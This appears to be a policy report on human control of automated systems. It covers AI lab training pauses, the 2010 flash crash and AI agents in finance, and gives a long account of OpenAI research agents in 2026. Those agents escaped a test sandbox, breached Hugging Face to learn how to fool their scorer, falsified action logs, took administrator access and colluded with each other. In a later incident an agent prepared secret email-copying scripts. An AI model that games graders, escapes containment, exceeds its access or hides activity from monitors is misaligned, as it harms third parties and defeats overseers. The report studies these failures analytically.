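OpenAI insists that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Several incidents in 2026 put this to the test.

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the same episode as the Hugging Face breach. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any model resisted the pause.

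Stopping one model did much less to slow the research as a whole. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and restricted it to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

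By these numbers, total computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent. If Astra had been using *A* and the other models *B*, then 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. The part of the fall in Astra's use that the other models did not offset was 0.15 × 0.592*A*, or about 0.09*A*, out of a total of 3.9*A*. OpenAI could control a particular model very well, but restricting one model is a poor way to control the pace of research when staff can switch the computers to other work. OpenAI draws much the same lesson and suggests that discussions of pace should cover what happens to the computing power.

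In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It announced in late October that it had resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents escaped in several ways using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that are harder to exploit may exist.

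NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now runs frontier training without internet access. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The pause in training was therefore useful, but it also revealed that OpenAI had been relying on flawed barriers.

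In September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks.

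These cases are good evidence that a company can stop its own unreleased systems for days or weeks, but much weaker evidence that it can stop them for longer. The training pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and none lasted long enough for a company to lose its place in the market.

### Why one company's pause may not be enough

Anthropic argued in June that a single developer could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who was in the lead. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic's post calls for the *option* of a pause, which the company expects it would use if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) overstated this position when it described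 the company as urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

Suppose two equally advanced developers would each rather both slow down than both race. A developer that races takes the lead if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and they end up with a result that neither wanted. Verification changes this, because a developer that can see its rival cheating can resume racing before it has lost much. How much verification helps depends on how far ahead a cheating developer could get before anyone noticed. Anthropic is pessimistic, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and arms-control regimes took decades to build.

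The argument is convenient for a company that doesn't want to stop alone, though that doesn't make it wrong. A better objection is that it proves less about short pauses than it seems to. OpenAI stopped twice within three months without waiting for anyone else, so competition clearly didn't rule out short pauses. The pressure should grow with the length of the pause, and nobody yet knows how long a company can stop before it becomes too strong.

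Governments could change the incentives by making everyone under their authority slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation and a broader slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

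The companies may be unable to arrange a long pause among themselves, but the American government could force one on the developers within its reach, so it is misleading to say simply that the industry cannot stop. The government has chosen not to force a pause, and it can reverse that choice, at least for now. A pause that also bound developers abroad would be harder because their governments would have to agree.

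### Control by companies and their owners

Some people would argue that control has passed to a few companies and their owners, and that talk of machines taking over distracts from this. Much supports this view. Company staff decided on every pause described above, when to end it and how much to tell the public. OpenAI writes that highly capable AI "must be democratically governed", but no electorate voted on whether training should resume on 1 October. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary. This accusation makes sense only if the companies could choose not to gamble.

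The view is right about who makes the decisions, but it can exaggerate how much those people control. Control depends on the goal, as Chin and colleagues insist. OpenAI's leaders can reliably keep a model off the market. They also wanted to keep their agents off the internet, but couldn't do so reliably. If Anthropic is right about competition, no company's owners can slow the industry by themselves. An owner may have more power over AI development than anyone else and still not have enough to get the outcome she wants.

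This does not necessarily mean that the public has lost a say it used to have, since private companies chose their own research programmes long before AI agents could help. But those choices are now more important, so the public's lack of a say in them matters more. For now, the evidence fits control by companies much better than control by AI. It would fit less well if the companies also began to delegate the choice of goals to AI, or if their supervision became a formality.

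### The researcher, the company and the public

An individual researcher still sets the goal, but she may do little else. In one Anthropic experiment, people chose an open problem in AI safety and decided how to score it, and Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap in that problem, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week, although the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A researcher can see everything her agents write, but if she runs several at once she will mostly read their reports. One Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". She can stop an agent and usually reverse a change to the code if she notices the problem. It is becoming less clear whether she could manage without the agents. Another employee had not written any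 code for about five months, and one OpenAI team has stopped holding help sessions for colleagues as attendance declined.

Anthropic sets its own goals, under pressure from competitors and investors, but has difficulty seeing what its agents do. In August it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action in advance and, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Mint reports that a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a human. Anthropic therefore controls its agents through its monitors. Those 50 cases may well be the most worrying ones the monitors found, but they don't reveal what the monitors missed,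 which reading a random sample as well would help find.

OpenAI can stop its systems, as the pauses showed, and can shelve a model before release, but it cannot undo everything its systems have done outside the company. It has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It managed without its best models for 11 days, but it used AI agents to test its repairs.

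The public has no direct part in setting the goals, and its government has mostly declined to set any for it. The public sees what companies publish and what outsiders such as METR are allowed to inspect. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which would be a real improvement if they can also publish findings the company would rather keep private. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, but they cannot stop a training run. A government could stop one if it acted in time, but Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, because they move so slowly. A late law could still stop further training, but it could not recall a model that people had already copied. Nobody outside the industry yet depends on AI research going this fast. People lived with a slower pace two years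 ago, and a pause in training would not switch off the systems they already use.

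## Automated trading and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in an episode now called the *flash crash*. Traders had minutes to decide what to do, and at the worst moment only seconds, whereas OpenAI's staff had days to decide how long to pause a model.

Computer programs did much of the trading. They were trading algorithms, not modern AI, and the rule behind the largest sale can be stated in one sentence. For a few minutes, the people who depended on the market had no control over what it did, even though the main programs seem to have worked as their owners intended. No program took control of the market or was designed to. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, and the flash crash is a clear example. It didn't depend on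 the programs being sophisticated, so something similar could happen with AI agents.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). Much of their account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically in Chicago. All times here are in New York time.

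Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

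The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although many of the contracts it had already sold had probably not yet reached anyone who wanted to keep them.

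A simplified model shows how such a rule can feed on itself. Suppose other trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. The volume *V* in minute *t* is then

*V*(*t*) = *B* + 0.09 × *m* × *V*(*t* − 1)

Volume settles at about 1.1 times *B* if *m* is 1, and at about 1.8 times *B* if *m* is 5. If *m* is 12, volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts or something stops it.

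In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compare this to a game of hot potato. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard responds when a chain of orders is about to move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the market reopened with an auction. The price steadied, then rose. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

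The strangest prices came after the halt, in individual shares. Traders who bought the cheap futures had been selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' programs stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. The staff worried that their data was wrong, that exchanges would later cancel their trades, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many of these firms withdrew from the market completely.

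Where no real buyers remained, orders to sell at any price met *stub quotes*, unrealistic placeholder prices that firms posted only because they were required to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, which came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

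### Why nobody could steer the market

The fund's program had its own working control loop, which read the volume, calculated how much to sell and sold it. But it used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, and that afternoon volume was high partly because traders were passing on contracts they didn't want to hold. The fund's staff had made their most important decision before 2:32, by choosing a rule that ignored the price.

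Every firm could stop its own program, and many did. Pressure on prices eases when sellers stop but gets worse when buyers do. Each firm was sensible to stop buying until it understood what was happening, but when many did so at once, the remaining sellers had almost nobody to sell to. Chin and colleagues distinguish *vertical* alignment, between a part of a system and the goals above it, from *horizontal* alignment, between the parts themselves. The programs mostly had good vertical alignment, because they served their own firms, but they had very little horizontal alignment, and nobody was responsible for providing it.

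Speed was only part of the problem, because somebody could have stopped the fund's program during the 13 minutes before the low point. It is less clear that anyone could have known this was the right thing to do. The exchange does not publish who is behind each order, so traders could see prices collapsing but not why, and regulators took nearly five months to work out the cause. In the last 15 seconds before the halt, no person could have understood the situation and acted on it.

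The exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini at once, and it used another program to do so. Its control was mediated, because people had chosen the trigger and the length of the halt in advance. The program could only halt trading, but that was enough because a futures market can stop for five seconds without hurting anybody. Monitoring the whole market instead of one firm's position also helped.

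### Who or what caused it

The fund's sale seems the obvious cause of the crash. According to New York Times coverage reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which used a widely available Barclays algorithm but chose the settings itself.

The regulators' figures show that the sale can't be the whole explanation. By 2:45, investors reducing their positions had sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance, of which the program had sold only about 35,000. The program sold its remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, speeding up from roughly 2,700 contracts a minute to 6,700, but prices still rose once buyers had returned. The lack of buyers therefore mattered at least as much as the sale.

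Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before to explain why there were so few buyers. The firms that normally buy from sellers and quickly resell, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. High-frequency traders' holdings were related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. An earlier draft of the paper, revised in 2014, concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by rushing to trade ahead of others. If so, their programs did harm by behaving normally in an unusual market, and a test on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger. The study is not fully independent of the official report, which drew on an early version of it, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

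The exchange's owner, CME Group, argued that its futures market kept absorbing orders "in an orderly fashion" while the stock market was in crisis. It pointed out that between 2:45 and 2:50, near the height of the crisis, futures prices moved in a much narrower range than the price of a fund that tracks the same index. But almost all of that period came after the five-second halt, so the comparison is better evidence that the halt worked than that the futures market was healthy before it.

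In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by *spoofing*. Spoofing means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. His fake sell orders could have made nervous traders think the market was weaker than it was. But he had done the same on many other days without a crash, so his orders were probably a contributing cause at most. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit", and the later prosecution is compatible with that.

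This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the crash as a whole. Sarao broke the law, but most of the others involved made ordinary trades or declined to trade, as they were entitled to do.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but none was triggered on 6 May. That June the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. It extended the rule to many more shares and funds in September. The SEC also clarified the rules on cancelling trades, because traders had told regulators that not knowing which trades would stand made them less willing to keep trading.

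Regulators later replaced the trial rule with price bands that block trades outside a moving range. They also set the first market-wide halt at a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500. This halt stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It gave people time to look for a reason to buy, but many still had good reason to sell, and on one of those days, 16 March, the index closed about 12 per cent down.

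### A severe loss that did not last

Firms set the goals of their own programs, and the fund completed the sale it wanted, but nobody chose the result for the market as a whole. Traders could see prices but not their causes. Each firm could stop its own program, and the exchange could halt all trading in its contract, but individual shares had no similar protection.

People could undo most of the effects, but not all. A small investor whose automatic order sold her shares at 55 per cent below their 2:40 price had no remedy, because the 60 per cent rule did not cover her trade. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual shares. They could not have run the whole market that way. But the public could manage without a stock market for a while, as it had in September 2001, when the New York Stock Exchange closed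 for four trading days.

On Stix and colleagues' scales of severity and persistence, the flash crash at 2:45 was severe in financial terms, because one of the world's busiest markets had almost no buyers. It was not persistent, because a five-second halt interrupted the fall in the E-mini, and no program worked against the halt. The companies whose shares had collapsed were still worth about as much as they had been at lunchtime, so buyers had a reason to return. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades, because a trade is an entry in a record. The crash might have lasted much longer if lenders had demanded cash from firms whose holdings had lost value, since those firms would have had to sell more.

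### AI agents in banks and markets

Central banks now worry that AI agents could cause a similar event. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) predicted that AI would probably transform many parts of the economy. In January 2026, a committee of MPs accused the bank of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to the risks. The bank disagreed and told the MPs that it was running simulations to find out whether AI agents would *herd*, meaning buy or sell together, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

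By the end of June the Bank of England had gone further. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said firms probably could not expect a person to oversee everything an AI agent does, as CNA reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The evidence from 2010 supports such measures, at least for markets where trading can safely stop.

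Agents don't seem to do much of the trading yet. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, though she warned that this could change quickly. The bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, published a survey of 196 financial firms in October. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results by level of autonomy:

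| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Two per cent of 196 firms is about four. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

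These figures count firms, not money, so a few large firms could matter far more than the percentages suggest. Ten of the 196 firms accounted for 62 per cent of the AI systems that respondents considered most important. Firms may also mean different things by "agent". *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating banks' claims of adoption sceptically because there is no clear definition.

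Some banks limit other people's agents as well as their own. Business Quarter reports that several financial institutions restrict third parties' automated access to customers' accounts. In June the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, proposed that firms define what their agents may do and require human approval for risky actions, such as transactions above a certain size. These proposals are not binding, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). They would probably help to prevent a single agent from making a disastrous payment, but they would do less to prevent thousands of agents from each making a small, permitted trade in the same direction at the same moment.

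The Bank of England's financial stability committee similarly warned in November that agents could destabilise markets even if each worked as intended. Herding seems more likely if many agents run on the same few models, and the survey found that three suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of firms' relationships with model providers. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also warned that trading agents might collude, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Both dangers remain largely hypothetical. The bank is studying them in simulated markets with AI agents as portfolio managers, and it believes agents still have limited use in the most important financial functions.

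The committee also worries about deposits. If customers' agents all moved savings out of a bank on the same rumour, the bank could run short of cash before its managers or regulators could respond. A halt would work much less well for deposits than it did for trading in Chicago, because people need their accounts to buy food and pay wages. For disruptions to banks' core systems, the Bank of England is considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions. That would be much harder to arrange than a five-second pause, and banks would have to prepare well in advance.

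## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models and data. The breach began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible. It then began shutting them down within hours. This is the clearest recent case of people suddenly losing control of AI agents, and it lasted as long as it did largely because the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know what the agents were doing. OpenAI had nothing comparable to the constant price monitoring that let an automatic safeguard halt the fall in futures in 2010.

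### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a flaw in a piece of software into a working attack. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without unrestricted internet access.

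Staff had several chances to notice that this wasn't happening. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a team saw signs of it as early as May, during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down a shared service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that agents were exchanging messages or why it mattered.

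The agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. At that point it knew that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose it was, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

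OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about agents taking over part of its research infrastructure, not about the break-in at Hugging Face. While responding to it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Each company had evidence the other lacked, and they identified the attacker by sharing it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

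| Date | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads to an ExploitGym run, which staff allow to continue | 23 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared service | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | 12 |
| 11 July | The breach of Hugging Face begins | 9 |
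| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | A new alert starts the investigation that finds the connection | 1 |

Blaming OpenAI for all 55 days would be harsh, because nobody in May could have known what would happen in July, and the May activity took place in different runs. The 23 days are harder to excuse, because on 27 June somebody considered stopping the agents and decided against it. That decision is understandable, since signs of hacking in a hacking test look like the test working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit brought by California, OpenAI read the alert that way. The monitoring tool worked, but the people who received its alert had no clear way to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it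 to respond sooner.

### What the agents were after

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what the agents did. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and roughly 700 later joined the attack.

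The great majority of the agents therefore took no part in the attack. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Contact with other agents seems to have made them much more likely to join, though the agents that found the board were already unusual, because most had been looking for a way to cheat.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were very persistent, and OpenAI had given them a great deal of time to work.

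OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's conclusion is more specific, and probably closer to the truth because it rests on the agents' own messages and reasoning. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the automated scorer to check also how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected.

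In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the research to be useful to all of them and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score. But their shared goal was still to pass a test, and METR's account contains no sign of a larger ambition.

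METR had good access, but its investigation had limits. There was so much text that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation did not cover the agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

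The records are also slightly suspect. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. METR found only small tests of falsification, aimed at the automated scorer and not at people, but could not rule out that it had missed more. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different records or different attempts. If agents can alter the records people use to reconstruct events, then even reviewing those events afterwards is a form of mediated control.

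### A careless company, or agents with goals of their own?

The more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic security. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the state's lawsuit and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair point about the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the tests continued after 27 June.

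OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The incident did combine impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents. But all three had already appeared during training, though agents only rarely improvised ways to exchange messages there. The report also shows that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the same report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

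OpenAI's later experiments also support the security explanation. When researchers ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions that customers get, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them. Even if they hold, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of 700 attackers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to a single instance of the research model, although that agent could draw on what many others had found.

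The *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, published in September 2026 by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way people could lose control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. The panel points out that no human directed the individual steps. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it notes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

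A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account was less alarmed about the agent's motive, saying it "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). This is compatible with the panel's concern, which doesn't depend on malice. An agent that will break into a company to pass a test has a goal that conflicts with what its developers intended, even if it does no damage once inside.

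Both explanations are probably right, because they answer different questions. Poor security explains why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them for so long, but not why they tried. The best available explanation for that is that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case OpenAI found, an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden answer, which made such copying more likely. Better barriers would have prevented this breach, but they have to hold every time, and agents are getting better at finding gaps in them. The evidence that agents had goals of their own therefore explains less about what went wrong in July but matters more for what might go wrong later.

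### "A big chunk of their own compute"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, counts what the agents did inside OpenAI as a significant loss of control. At a conference in November, he said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to agents that escaped, broke into Hugging Face and then came back (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

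OpenAI's report supports part of this. On 19 July agents obtained the highest level of administrator access to a group of OpenAI's machines and to credentials for other internal services. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages, and rebuilt the affected systems. That is a serious loss of control by any ordinary standard. It is less clear that the machines made up "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing power, and the story of agents coming back oversimplifies what happened. OpenAI treats the activity on its own systems as separate from the events that led to the breach of Hugging Face. Some of the agents of 19 July ran on a different model, and they regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

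Having administrator access is also different from having sole control. The agents could do a great deal of damage, but OpenAI could still lock them out, and did so once it knew. After the agents took over and before the staff responded, both could change the system, but only the agents were doing so. Russell may be right that the same thing could easily happen in financial markets. A day's delay would matter much more there.

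Ritika Verma's essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), argues that AI companies tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do. Verma argues that people can't contain or control agents without that ability.

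The July timeline fits her argument well. OpenAI took weeks to understand that it had to contain the agents, and then hours to start. Containment doesn't always require monitoring, since agents on computers with no outside connection would struggle to reach Hugging Face. But OpenAI had believed that its own barrier was strong enough. A developer with no way of noticing an escape learns about it from whoever the agents reached, as OpenAI partly did. Containment and detection both failed in July, but they are best understood as two protections that should fail independently.

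### Which definitions count it as a loss of control

The definitions that gave different answers about the wholesaler's deleted records also disagree about this much larger event.

| Definition | Loss of control? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, both editions, and the Singapore Consensus | No | OpenAI had a clear way to regain control, at a bearable cost |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if read literally | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, though it could shut them down |
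| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yes, unless all three abilities must be missing | Directing and constraining the agents failed, but stopping them worked once OpenAI tried |
| China's Framework 2.0 | No | No evidence of self-awareness or of competing with humanity for control |
| Tsinghua CISS | Yes | The agents did not operate as people intended |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Arguable | Oversight failed, but it is unclear how bad the consequences could have been |
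| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguable | The operator did not prevent the harm, but it could have |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes | The developers failed to predict or steer the models |
| Stix and colleagues | A deviation | The damage was probably far below $1.4 billion |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for some goals | OpenAI could not keep its agents inside the test, but neither company lost control of its business |
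| Full loss of control, as this report uses the term | No | People could stop the agents, and did |

Nearly all of the disagreement over whether the event was a loss of control is about recovery. Definitions that require control to be very hard to regain exclude the event, and those that require only that people could not direct the system at the time include it. Both answers are compatible with the same facts about July. On the scale used by Stix and colleagues, the event was far from a disaster. Even if the repairs had cost $50 million, a figure used only for illustration, it would score 52, while the boundary of a bounded loss is 62.

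The incident involved both passive loss of control and something close to active loss. The passive loss came first, when staff had an alert in front of them and could have stopped the run but did not. Agents also worked to deceive the automated scorer, which was part of what people relied on to see what the models were doing. That comes close to active loss, although OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

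### Incidents disclosed since

The breach led companies to look for similar cases, and they found many. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Late that month, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

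In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The nine days in the Hugging Face case were short by comparison. Hugging Face had noticed the intruder itself and announced it, which gave OpenAI something to compare its own evidence with. A victim that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to discover it and report it to them.

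This matters especially for public bodies that hold sensitive records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that emerged after July. According to Infobae, California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a foreign government's databases containing health information. Patients would have no way to find out that an agent had read their records, and neither they nor their government could have switched the agent off.

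OpenAI disclosed a very different incident on 18 November. A few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. People could see what the agent had prepared before it had any effect, so there was nothing to undo. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it isn't sure.

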